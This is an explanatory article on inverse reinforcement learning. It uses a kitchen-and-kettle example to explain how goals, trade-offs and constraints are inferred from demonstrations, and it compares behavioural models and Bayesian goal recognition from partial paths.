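# Using inverse reinforcement learning to infer what a person is trying to achieve in a task

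## What inverse reinforcement learning is and what it recovers

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's objective from its behaviour. The term also refers to the machine-learning methods for solving this problem. The objective usually takes the form of a reward function, which gives situations or actions a numerical score, and the agent is assumed to try to maximise the total. Researchers have applied IRL to the behaviour of helicopter pilots, taxi drivers and pedestrians.

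Suppose an observer watches a person pick up a kettle and fill it at the kitchen tap. The person probably wanted a full kettle. A bolder inference is that they want tea, and a more cautious one is that they may have wanted water in any vessel and the kettle was nearest. To choose between these explanations, the observer needs a model of the kitchen and some idea of how a person with a given objective would behave in it.

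### The kitchen as a decision process

A *state* describes the environment at one moment. If the person can stand on any of 20 floor squares, the kettle can be in five places (the counter, the stove, either of two shelves, or the person's hand), and it is either empty or full, there are 20 × 5 × 2 = 200 states. The *actions* are what the person can do: step to a neighbouring square, lift the kettle, put it down, or run the tap. *Transition probabilities* are the chances of each next state, given the current state and the action. A step forward nearly always succeeds, while holding a kettle under a tap might fill it 98 times in 100 and splash the person the other two.

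The model's one structural requirement is the Markov property, which means that the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action. If an earlier event still matters, such as someone having filled the kettle, the state has to include it.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. It covers all 200 states, including those the person never visits. The *reward function* R assigns the scores. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes several forms it can take. It can score a state (the kettle is full), an action in a state (lifting something heavy), or a whole transition (spilling water while moving from one square to the next). The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay.

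States, actions, transition probabilities, reward function and discount factor together make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. The value of a policy π from a starting state s₀ is the discounted reward that a person following it can expect:

V^π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on this measure, whatever the starting state.

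Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching a state with a full kettle, where the task ends, and 0 everywhere else. Suppose also that γ is 0.9 and, for simplicity, that every action succeeds. A route that fills the kettle in five actions is then worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, while one that takes seven is worth about 0.48. Someone maximising this reward takes the shorter route, even though the reward function has no term for distance. Knowing the *goal state* (here, any of the 100 states with a full kettle) therefore lets us predict the whole path towards it, so the path is evidence about the goal.

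In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward function, and the algorithm searches for a policy that scores well on it, usually by trial and error. The reward is obvious in chess, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. It is much less obvious for a task like scrambling eggs. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the observer has a set of *demonstrations*, which are recorded sequences of states and actions, and a Markov decision process (MDP) whose reward function is missing. The observer then looks for the reward function that best explains the demonstrations.

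IRL resembles revealed preference, the idea familiar to psychologists and economists that people's choices show what they want. According to AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), work on eliciting preferences typically deals with single-step decisions, whereas IRL deals with sequences of them. In a kitchen, for example, one step towards the counter may also be a step towards the window, so an observer needs to see several steps to begin to tell which one the person is heading for.

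In practice the inversion is mostly a search. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes it as two nested loops. The outer loop proposes a reward function, and the inner loop solves the MDP to predict how someone with that reward would act. The outer loop then adjusts the proposal according to how well the predicted behaviour fits the recorded behaviour. Inferring objectives from actions therefore requires being able to predict actions from objectives. To make that prediction possible, the classical version of the problem assumes that the observer sees every state and knows every transition probability. This assumption is mild for a task involving taps and kettles, but it would not be for the work of a surgeon or a bond trader.

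### Why not simply copy the actions?

An easier way to use a demonstration is to imitate it. The crudest method is to replay the recorded motions in order. A more sophisticated method, *behaviour cloning*, treats the demonstrations as examples that each pair a state with an action, and fits a policy to them by ordinary supervised learning. It uses no reward function and doesn't require the person to have acted sensibly. In their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe the approach as simple, effective and broadly applicable.

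Now suppose that overnight someone moves the kettle from the counter to a shelf. A robot replaying yesterday's motions walks to the counter, closes its gripper where the kettle used to be, and runs the tap with no kettle under it. The cloned policy is in trouble too. Yesterday's demonstration took five actions and so passed through six of the 200 states. None of those six is among the 40 states in which the kettle is on that shelf, so the cloned policy has to extrapolate in all 40. Gammelli and colleagues call this problem *covariate shift*, a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the learner meets once it is running. It can arise even when nobody moves the kettle. A small error puts the learner in a slightly unfamiliar state, where it makes a larger error, and so on until it reaches a state the demonstrator never visited.

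An observer who has inferred the goal can find a new route, because a full kettle is still worth 1 and only the starting state of the MDP has changed since yesterday. Solving the MDP for this reward gives an action in all 200 states, including the 40 with the kettle on that shelf. This ability to plan from a new starting state is the main argument for recovering objectives. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task." It is certainly more succinct here, since it needs only one condition, while the policy needs an entry for each of the 200 states.

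A recovered reward function can sometimes transfer to new conditions. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment by Fu, Luo and Levine, who disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" at test time. An ant trained by an imitation method failed completely, while a reward function recovered by a different method allowed the ant to develop a new crawling gait. But the proof that this second method recovers the right reward (up to a constant) holds only where the outcome of each action is certain and the reward depends on the state alone.

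An inferred objective carries over to a new setting when it is right or nearly right, but a wrong one can fail there as badly as a copied action. Suppose the observer had inferred "some vessel is full of water", which fits yesterday's recording exactly as well as "the kettle is full". If the kettle were on the shelf and a jug were by the sink, a person with the first objective would fill the jug, while a person with the second would go to the shelf for the kettle. Rawat and Rust give a driving example in which a car learns its reward from city traffic, fails to separate what drivers want from how city traffic happens to move, and then drives badly in the countryside.

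How much this matters depends on what the inference is for. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish cases where the goal is to learn the reward itself from *apprenticeship learning*, where the reward is a means to learning a policy. It matters less for apprenticeship learning. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, though they note that it may never recover that function. Such a policy is enough for a robot doing the same job in the same kitchen, but it may reveal very little about what the person was trying to achieve.

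### The goal, the trade-offs and the values

"What is this person trying to achieve?" can mean several things, and a single reward function tends to blur them.

In the narrowest sense, what a person is trying to achieve is the goal state of the current task, such as a full kettle, a watered plant or a clean sink. The candidate goals are usually few and easy to name, and the inferred goal corresponds to a set of states. Cognitive scientists call this inference *inverse planning*, which means estimating how probable the observed actions would be if the person were planning for each candidate goal.

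The observer may also want to infer the trade-offs the person makes on the way to the goal. Suppose the second step of the five-action route crosses a wet patch on the floor, and the person walks around it, taking seven actions. A reward for a full kettle cannot explain the detour by itself, so the observer adds a *feature*, a measured property of a state or path, for standing on wet floor, with an unknown penalty w. Assuming a discount factor of 0.9, the short route is now worth 0.59 − 0.81w and the dry one 0.48. If the person saw the patch and planned perfectly, the detour implies that w is more than about 0.14, or roughly a seventh of the reward for a full kettle. This is only a lower bound, since a mild dislike of wet socks and a strong fear of slipping would both produce the same detour.

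Much of the practical use of IRL is in learning how people make trade-offs when their goal is already known. Drivers tell Google Maps their destination, but not how they weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery against each other. Rawat and Rust describe how Google's researchers estimated these trade-offs from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. They believe it is the largest published application of IRL. The helicopter work that first brought the field wide attention also involved learning trade-offs. According to Arora and Doshi, researchers learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features and used the resulting reward to teach a real helicopter advanced manoeuvres. Few pilots could have written down a weight for each feature, which is the usual argument for learning trade-offs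 from behaviour instead of asking people for them.

A person also has general values, meaning what they care about, or would endorse on reflection, across situations that have nothing to do with kettles. The kitchen model cannot represent these values, because nothing in it stands for friendship or wages. A host making tea for a friend and a waiter making tea for a stranger can leave identical recordings, and an observer fitting a reward function to those 200 states will infer the same objective for both, a full kettle. Adding cups and guests to the model would help, but the apparent goal would then move from the full kettle to the poured tea to the contented guest, and nothing in the recording shows where to stop. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction to IRL, lists reasoning about people's values among the things people still do better than machines and presents IRL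 as a step towards closing that gap. People disagree about whether objectives inferred from tasks can ever add up to values. In an IRL paper, "the reward function" means only the objective within one modelled task.

### Where the idea came from

The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, a three-page abstract for a learning theory conference in July 1998. He was interested partly in animals, which can't tell us what they are optimising. The abstract cites studies of how bees forage and why horses change from a trot to a gallop.

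Two years later, Ng and Russell published the first algorithms for the problem and gave two motives for solving it. The first was scientific. If reinforcement learning is a plausible model of how humans and animals learn, researchers need to find out what reward they are pursuing. The second was to obtain a reward function for building an agent that behaves successfully in some domain. Ng and Russell separated the case where the observer knows the entire policy from the case they called more realistic, where the observer has only a finite set of recorded trajectories. They also found that any given behaviour is optimal under many reward functions, including the one that is zero everywhere, a difficulty that has occupied the field ever since.

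Other disciplines studied much the same problem earlier under other names. Control theorists have worked on *inverse optimal control* since a 1964 paper by Rudolf Kalman. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) treats it as the same problem as IRL, though Arora and Doshi reserve the term for methods that recover a policy. Economists call their version *structural estimation* and use it to predict behaviour in situations that past data don't cover, much as in the example of the robot with the missing kettle. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, so past data contain few examples of how Danes would behave under a lower tax. Economists inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then computed how people with those preferences would behave under other taxes.

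Rawat and Rust describe the economic and machine-learning literatures as independent in origin, although Russell cites Rust in his abstract on whether people behave as dynamic programming (the standard mathematics for solving an MDP) prescribes. The two fields have since converged on nearly the same formula for how likely a person is to choose each action, but they still explain it differently. Economists attribute choices that look random to something the person knows and the observer cannot see, while much of the IRL literature treats the randomness as part of the policy itself.

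## Choosing the candidate goals and the model of human behaviour

An observer must first decide which goals the person might have and how someone with each goal would act. The second assumption is called the *behavioural model*. Both decisions limit what the inference can find. If the person wants to fill a jug but every candidate goal concerns the kettle, the inference will favour whichever kettle goal best fits the person's actions, even if it fits poorly. If the behavioural model doesn't allow for absent-mindedness, the inference will treat a stray step towards the window as evidence of an interest in the window.

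### A state, or a condition on states

The simplest candidate is a single goal state. Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, write its reward function as

R_g(s) = C if s = g, and 0 otherwise,

where g is the goal state and C is any positive number. The kitchen has 200 states, so it has 200 candidates of this kind. The form suits journeys. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled taxi trips in Pittsburgh and made each destination an *absorbing state*, where the trip ends and no further costs arise. A short list of destinations needs little data, because a few steps in one direction can already make some of them much less likely than others.

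In the kitchen, a single state is too specific to serve as a goal. It fixes the person's square, the kettle's place and whether the kettle is full, so holding a full kettle at the tap and holding it one square to the left count as different goals. Someone who just wants a full kettle would accept any of 100 states, all of which are covered by the condition "the kettle is full". If a condition can either fix or ignore each of the three facts, there are 21 × 6 × 3 = 378 conditions, including the empty one that every state satisfies. That list is manageable, but allowing any set of states would give 2²⁰⁰ candidates, so someone has to decide in advance which conditions to consider.

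When candidate goals are conditions on the final state, every final state satisfies many of them, but the person cared about only a few. *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) measured how much this can mislead, using 96 filmed demonstrations in a mock kitchen. People cooked tomato soup or spam while a box or bottle stood in the way. Sometimes putting that object in a new place was part of the goal, and sometimes the person was only clearing a path. A method that took everything true in the last frame as the goal never recovered the exact goal. A method that listed the conditions the person's actions had brought about recovered it 24 per cent of the time.

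Huang and colleagues' own method compared the object's path with the least-effort path for each possible purpose. For example, if a person carried a box all the way to the storage area when a small push would have cleared the way, they probably intended to store it. The method identified the exact goal only 47 per cent of the time, even though it was given a list of possible conditions in advance.

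### Goals with an order

Suppose the person looks out of the window and then fills the kettle. A reward for standing at the window is given again at every step the person stays there, so someone maximising it might never leave. The modeller can fix this by recording in the state whether the person has already been to the window, but that doubles the number of states in the kitchen model to 400, and a second record of this kind doubles it again.

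Another option is to explain the demonstration as a series of subgoals, each with its own simple reward. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) proposed a method that automatically partitions the recorded actions and finds a simple reward for each group, which avoids a computationally intensive search for one complicated reward that explains all the actions. The number of subgoals has no upper limit, so the method can describe very intricate behaviour, but it can also explain away almost any action as the pursuit of another subgoal. For example, if a person takes a wrong step and turns back, the method could fit a subgoal to that step even if it was a slip.

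Šošić and colleagues found the original method prone to this confusion because its grouping ignores where and when each action happened. Their version makes nearby or consecutive actions more likely to share a subgoal. It predicted behaviour better than the original and the other IRL methods they tried, even when the true reward was spread over many states and there were no real subgoals.

Inferring subgoals requires recordings that cover every subtask, since each subtask's reward is inferred mostly from the steps within it. Prakash (2019), in *Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Motion Capture Data*, split the task of setting a table for one person into ordered subtasks and learned a separate reward for each. In cross-validation, the model succeeded 83 per cent of the time at the top level of the task and 84 per cent on average at the middle levels.

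A logical formula can state the order explicitly. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) combines conditions that must always hold, events that must eventually happen, and constraints on which events must come before others. In the kitchen, the formula might require the person to stay off the wet patch, get a full kettle onto the stove, and fill it before putting it there. Such *specifications* are easy to read and combine. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) make this the main argument for specifications in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, since rewards added together ad hoc can interfere with each other.

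But a demonstration either satisfies a specification or it doesn't, so the formula cannot express how long a detour is worth taking. The list of candidates is again a problem, because it is often infinite (*Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, 2021). *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) keeps numerical rewards but lets them depend on history, which it tracks with a small automaton called a *reward machine*.

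### Trade-offs and prohibitions

To express how much the person minds the wet floor, the observer can use a weighted sum of features:

R(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + … + θ_k f_k(s)

One feature f might be a full kettle and another a wet floor, and each weight θ measures how much the person cares about that feature. The weighted sum leaves out anything that has no feature. If the modeller doesn't include the wet floor, a detour around it looks like carelessness or a preference for walking further. The sum also can't represent that a wet floor matters only when the kettle is full, unless the modeller adds a feature for that combination.

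Fitting the weights (covered in a later section) takes a moderate amount of data. Ziebart and colleagues described roads with 22 features and used roughly 1,850 taxi trips to fit the weights. They assumed that drivers weigh the features the same way wherever they are going, so trips to different destinations all help fit the same weights. In the kitchen, a walk to the fridge would likewise be evidence about how much the person minds the wet patch.

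A *constraint* is a set of states or actions that a person rules out whatever the reward, whereas a penalty only makes them less attractive. Suppose the penalty for the wet patch is 0.2, on the scale where a full kettle is worth 1. That is enough to justify the seven-action detour from the previous section. But if the only dry route took 20 actions, it would be worth 0.9²⁰, or 0.12, while the wet route would be worth 0.59 − 0.81 × 0.2, or 0.43, so the person would walk through the wet patch. Someone with a constraint against entering the patch would still take the 20 actions.

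*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) describes an algorithm that infers constraints while holding the reward fixed. The algorithm predicts how a person pursuing that reward would move if nothing were forbidden, then looks for the prohibition that best explains the difference between this prediction and the recorded behaviour. Suppose each action has a reward of −1, and three routes lead to a full kettle: five actions across the wet patch, seven around it, or nine through a far corner. Under the path-level model described below, with β set to 1, the routes' predicted probabilities are 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent. Every recorded trip takes the seven-action route. Forbidding the wet patch raises the probability of that route from 11.7 to 88 per cent, while forbidding the corner raises it only to 11.9. The algorithm therefore forbids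 the wet patch first, then keeps adding prohibitions until the improvement from another one falls below a threshold. It cannot forbid a square that the person has crossed.

Constraint inference takes what the person pursues from the assumed reward and infers what they avoid from the high-reward paths they don't use. This works only if the reward is right, because someone who enjoys a longer walk looks just like someone obeying a rule. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that different combinations of reward and constraints can account for the same demonstrations, which is why these methods generally take the reward as known and look for the smallest set of constraints. Scobee and Sastry first learned a reward from walks across an empty room, then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. The algorithm detected the obstacle but also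 marked three patches of open floor as forbidden.

False prohibitions like these are the usual failure when data are scarce. In the example above, forbidding the far corner as well as the wet patch would raise the probability of the recorded route from 88 to 100 per cent. That increase is enough to pass the threshold Scobee and Sastry used, even though the person has shown only that they prefer seven actions to nine. If only the wet patch were off limits, about one trip in eight would pass through the corner under the model, and a single such trip would show that the corner is allowed. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with 20 simulated trajectories, half from a walker who liked grass and half from one who liked rocks. Neither walker could enter water. The method recovered both preferences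 and the ban on water, but it also banned ordinary squares that neither walker had visited.

The opposite error is to miss a prohibition because people would rarely do the prohibited thing anyway. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was to the right and hardly anyone would have made that move even if it were allowed. The algorithm also can't treat the puddle as off limits if the person steps in it even once.

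Constraints can also apply for only part of a task. For example, keeping the kettle upright matters once it is full. Park, Noseworthy and colleagues (2020) infer such temporary constraints together with goals in *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The amount of data needed depends on what the observer knows about the constraint's shape. If the observer knows the wet patch is a circle, only its centre and radius have to be inferred. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) describe methods that exploit a known form as highly data-efficient, while those that represent the constraint with a neural network usually need extensive exploration. Zhang and colleagues reduce that need by simulating paths close to the demonstration that would have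 earned more reward, and treating the person's failure to take them as evidence of a constraint. However, *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) warns that existing approaches may need many demonstrations.

### Neural network rewards

A neural network can represent almost any reward on the states it receives as input, including rewards based on combinations of features that nobody thought to write down. In a kitchen with 200 states, a table with one number per state is just as flexible, and it makes the problem with this flexibility easier to see. A five-action demonstration misses 194 of those states, and the observer learns only that none of them was attractive enough to draw the person away. A huge number of different tables fit that evidence, so the choice among them depends more on the starting values and the training procedure than on the person.

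Flexible models can work very well with enough data, as Google's route model did with its millions of trips. But when Huang and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network on fewer than 50 kitchen videos to predict the goal directly, it recovered the exact goal only 17 per cent of the time. That network predicted goals, not rewards, but the shortage of examples would affect either. Nor can anyone read the goal off a neural reward. To find out whether the person wanted a full kettle or any full vessel, an observer has to test the network on new situations. And like a weighted sum, a network cannot take account of an earlier visit to the window unless the state records it.

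### How reliably do people pursue their goals?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that most IRL algorithms use one of three behavioural models: perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality or maximum causal entropy. All of them start from the value of an action. Let Q(s, a) be the discounted reward that a person can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Under perfect optimality,

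P(a|s) > 0 only if Q(s, a) is the highest value available in s.

This is a demanding assumption, because a single wasted step rules out the correct goal, even if everything else fits. For example, if the floor is dry and the person takes seven actions to fill the kettle when five would do, the model assigns that path a probability of zero under the goal of a full kettle.

The Boltzmann model allows for mistakes, and makes costly ones rarer than cheap ones:

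P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)), or P(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a)) for short.

The sum runs over every action a′ available in s, and β is the *rationality coefficient*. Suppose the person can begin either the five-action route, worth 0.59, or a seven-action route, worth 0.48. When β is 0, they choose at random. They begin the shorter route 53 per cent of the time when β is 1, 75 per cent when it is 10, and 99.6 per cent when it is 50. As β grows without limit, the model approaches one in which the person always chooses the best action.

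These percentages depend on the scale of the reward. If a full kettle were worth 100 instead of 1, a β of 0.1 would give the same behaviour as a β of 10 does now. Šošić and colleagues object that assuming a larger reward makes the person look more competent, even though the task and the best way of doing it are the same. Values of β from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same reward scale.

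Discounting causes a related problem, because it makes an equally direct step stronger evidence for a near goal than for a distant one. Wasting two actions lowers the discounted reward by 0.11 when the goal is five actions away, but by only 0.02 when it is 20 away. With β at 10, the person takes the better of the two steps 75 per cent of the time in the first case and 56 per cent in the second. Šošić and colleagues point out that the recording may have stopped before the person arrived, and suggest that any preference for nearby goals belongs in the prior, meaning the observer's beliefs before seeing any actions.

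They also found that, given a short path heading straight up a grid, the Boltzmann model gave unreasonably high probability to goals in the upper corners and along the border. In their version of the reward, the person collects C at every visit to the goal, which favours goals where it is easy to remain. Making the goal absorbing prevents the person from collecting C repeatedly. Their own solution is to judge each action by its advantage over the alternatives, not by its absolute value. They note that such quirks matter less for predicting what the person will do next than for locating the goal, so good predictions don't guarantee that the inferred goal is right.

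*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists several justifications for using an exponential model. The model follows from Luce's choice axiom, a principle from mathematical psychology that implies the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. It is also the least committed distribution that matches certain features of the observed behaviour, and it can describe someone who has to spend effort finding out which option is best. The same paper argues that random noise cannot account for all the ways people fall short of optimal behaviour. A later section covers biased and limited planners.

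### Choosing steps or choosing routes

The action-level model has the person make a fresh choice at every step. Ziebart and colleagues apply the exponential to whole paths instead:

P(path) = exp(βR(path)) / Σ exp(βR(path′))

Here R(path) is the total reward along the path, and the sum runs over all feasible paths. Ziebart and colleagues omit β and capture its effect in the size of the reward weights. The formula comes from the principle of *maximum entropy*. Many distributions over paths would match the average features of the demonstrations, and this one is the most even of them. At high β the person takes the best path. At β = 0 every path is equally likely, though the actions available at a given step may not be.

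Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three routes from A to B that earn the same reward. Routes 1 and 2 share their first step and then fork, while route 3 is separate from the start. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. In the action model, the person first chooses between two steps, each with a probability of one half because both lead to equally good routes. Route 3 therefore gets one half, while routes 1 and 2 get one quarter each because the other half splits again at the fork. Changing β does not affect these probabilities, because the rewards are equal.

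Suppose 300 people spread themselves evenly, 100 to a route. An observer using the action model expects 150 of them to take the shared first step but sees 200. The observer can explain the extra 50 only by assigning routes 1 and 2 a reward that is higher by ln 2 (about 0.69) if β is 1. If those routes happen to pass the window, the observer will wrongly conclude that people like the window. An observer using the path model can just as easily make the reverse mistake. If people decide step by step, so that half take route 3 and a quarter take each of the others, this observer will credit route 3 with a bonus of the same size.

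The distortion is largest when routes have similar rewards and some parts of the environment offer many more branches than others. It does most harm when the observer is estimating trade-offs, because the spurious 0.69 becomes part of the estimated weight. It matters less for choosing between a few well-separated goals. After one step, the models differ only in whether they give the shared step a probability of a half or two thirds, and later steps will often show which goal the person is pursuing. If one route is clearly best and β is high, both models put nearly all the probability on it.

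The evidence on which model describes people better is mixed. On 7,403 taxi trips held back for testing, Ziebart and colleagues found a small advantage for the path model, whose most likely route covered 78.8 per cent of the distance the driver actually took, against 77.3 per cent for the action model. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) showed that the path model can mispredict people's choices when some of the options are very similar. People online were asked to pick a route past an obstacle. With one good route on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. Other participants saw the same left-hand route alongside three very similar ones on the right. The path model predicted that 23 per cent of this group would go left, but 41 per cent did.

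People apparently treat near-duplicates almost as a single option. If routes 1 and 2 differ by one floor tile, the true split is therefore probably closer to 25% for each of them and 50% for route 3 than to a third for each route. The action model would get this roughly right, but only because the similar routes happen to share a first step. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the test group had only 37 people, who chose among drawings on a grid.

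Bobu and colleagues propose dividing each path's weight by how many similar paths surround it. Without this correction, the observer learns too little from a demonstration that resembles many other possible paths and too much from an unusual one. They tested this with 12 people who guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. When the robot had to keep the mug away from a laptop, the corrected model gave more consistent inferences from a single demonstration, but only when the researchers compared that demonstration with 100 or fewer sampled paths. The advantage disappeared with 300 or more. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the uncorrected model was more consistent.

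The path model's formula is exact only when each action has only one possible result. Ziebart and colleagues' extension to uncertain results assumes that chance has little effect on what people do, which is reasonable for a tap that splashes two times in 100. The maximum *causal* entropy model handles chance properly. It returns to modelling individual actions, using a modified Q that counts all the good continuations after an action, not only the best one. Skalse and Abate suggest why people might behave like this. A traveller who could miss a connection may sensibly choose a direct train over a slightly faster journey with changes.

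Any model the observer picks will be wrong to some degree, but some errors are harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that an observer who assumes the Boltzmann model with the wrong β can still recover a reward that ranks all policies correctly, but that this guarantee does not cover any other kind of error in the model. Skalse and Abate found that even a slightly wrong discount factor or transition probability can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. In the kitchen, finding out how often the tap splashes is therefore worth more effort than fine-tuning β.

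### A short list or a flexible reward?

A short list of goals suits an observer who has one or two recordings and a question whose answer can be named. The calculation takes little computation, and anyone can read the result and object to it. The weakness of a short list is that the probabilities of the listed goals must add up to one. Suppose the recorded path has a probability of one in 1,000 if the person wants a full kettle and one in 100,000 if they want a clean sink. Starting from even odds, the observer ends up 99 per cent sure of the kettle, even though neither goal explains the path well. It therefore helps to check how probable the path is under the best goal, as well as that goal's share of the total, and to include a "something else" candidate, such as a person moving at random.

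A flexible reward makes more sense when the destination is already known, recordings are plentiful, and the aim is to predict behaviour in much the same environment. It also helps when every goal on the list fits badly and the observer does not know what is missing. The observer may then find a new candidate in the fitted reward, such as a square that people repeatedly go out of their way to visit.

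The two can also be combined, as Ziebart and colleagues did with a list of possible destinations and one set of 22 weights shared by all trips. In the kitchen, the list could contain a few conditions (a full kettle, a full vessel of any kind, a clean sink), with two or three weights for factors such as distance and wet floor, estimated from other tasks where possible. There is little point in estimating much more than that from a single recording of one person filling one kettle.

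## Inferring a goal state from part of a demonstration

An observer often needs to know the goal before the person reaches it. If a robot is supposed to fetch the mugs while someone fills the kettle, recognising the goal once the kettle is on the stove is too late. Partway through, the observer has only a few steps and a list of candidate goals. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(g | path so far) = P(path so far | g) P(g) / Σ P(path so far | g′) P(g′)

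P(g) is the prior for goal g. P(path so far | g) is the *likelihood*, the probability of these steps if the person were heading for g, and it comes from the behavioural model. The sum runs over every candidate g′, which makes the results add up to one. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability of the goal given the steps.

### The likelihood of an unfinished path

The path-level model from the previous section gives probabilities to complete paths. If each step costs 1 and C is the total cost of a path, the probability of a complete path to goal g is

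P(path | g) = exp(−βC(path)) / Z(start → g)

where Z(start → g) is the sum of exp(−βC) over all paths from the start to g. Now suppose the person has got as far as a point x. Any path from x to g could complete the journey, so the probability of the steps so far is the combined probability of all the complete paths that begin with them:

P(path so far | g) = exp(−βC(path so far)) × Z(x → g) / Z(start → g)

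The first factor is the same for every goal, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. That leaves the total weight of all paths from the current point to the goal, divided by the total weight of all paths from the start to the goal. Without the division, a goal two squares away would score higher than one four squares away, even if the person was walking equally directly towards both.

The observer can find Z by working backwards from the goal. Z is 1 at the goal, and at any other square it is e^−β times the sum of Z over the neighbouring squares. The observer needs to do this calculation only once per goal for the whole walk.

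A cheaper version keeps only the shortest path in each sum. If d is the length of the shortest route between two points, the likelihood becomes

P(path so far | g) ∝ exp(−β × extra steps), where extra steps = steps taken + d(x, g) − d(start, g).

The extra steps are how much longer the whole journey will be than the shortest route from the start to g, assuming the person goes straight to g from now on. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019) leaves out the steps already taken and uses the cost of reaching g from the last seen position minus the cost of reaching it from the start. This gives the same posteriors, because the steps taken are the same for every goal.

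### Three steps across a kitchen

Suppose the kitchen floor is a five-by-five grid, and the person moves one square north, south, east or west at each step. They start in the southwest corner, (0,0), where the coordinates count squares east and then north. The kettle is at (4,0), the sink at (2,4) and the fridge at (0,4). The three priors are equal and β is 1. From the start, the shortest routes to the kettle, sink and fridge take four, six and four steps.

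The person takes two steps east, to (2,0). The kettle is now two steps away and the sink four, so the person could still be on a shortest path to either. The fridge is six steps away, so reaching it would take eight steps in total instead of the minimum of four. The weights are therefore 1, 1 and e^−4 (about 0.018), and the posteriors are 0.50 for the kettle, 0.50 for the sink and 0.01 for the fridge. The two steps nearly rule out the fridge but, on this calculation, do not distinguish the kettle from the sink.

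If the person takes another step east, to (3,0), the probability that the goal is the kettle rises to 0.88. Someone heading for the sink would have wasted two steps, one going east and one coming back, so the odds shift toward the kettle by a factor of e², about 7.4. If the person steps north from (2,0) instead, the probability of the sink becomes 0.87. Either way, the observer learns much more about kettle versus sink from this third step than from the first two, because the routes to them divide at (2,0).

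With β at 0.5, the same step east raises the probability that the kettle is the goal only to 0.71. The observer expects people to waste steps more often than with β at 1, so the odds shift by a factor of only 2.7. A robot programmed to act at 80 per cent confidence would do so with β at 1 but wait with β at 0.5. Being 88 per cent sure of a goal therefore depends on an assumption about how reliably people walk straight to their goals.

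The prior matters most where the path is least informative. Suppose this person goes to the kettle three times as often as to either the sink or the fridge. At (2,0), the kettle then has a probability of 0.75, and its whole lead over the sink comes from the prior. A step north still makes the sink the most probable goal, but with a probability of 0.70 instead of 0.87.

Aimless steps don't affect the posteriors. If the person had first stepped north, come back and then walked to (2,0), the path would have two more unnecessary steps for every goal, and the posteriors would still be 0.50, 0.50 and 0.01. The detour would only make the path less likely under all three goals.

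### What the shortcut leaves out

The kettle and the sink tie partly because the formula that needs less computation uses only the length of the best route and ignores how many routes there are. Suppose the person never wastes a step. Only one shortest route leads to the kettle, straight along the wall, and they are on it. Fifteen shortest routes lead to the sink, and only one begins with two steps east. Someone choosing at random among the shortest routes would begin this way every time if they wanted the kettle, but one time in 15 if they wanted the sink. The full path sum therefore gives the kettle a probability of 15/16, or 0.94. The action-level model, in which the person makes a new choice at each square, gives it 0.80.

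The best figure depends on how people cross rooms. Most of the 15 routes zigzag, which few people do when crossing a kitchen. If everyone heading for the sink makes a single turn, half of them will go east first, and the probability of the kettle is 0.67. The experiment on near-duplicate routes in the previous section also suggests that counting all 15 separately exaggerates the difference. But the kettle is the most likely goal in all of these calculations, so 0.50 is probably too low.

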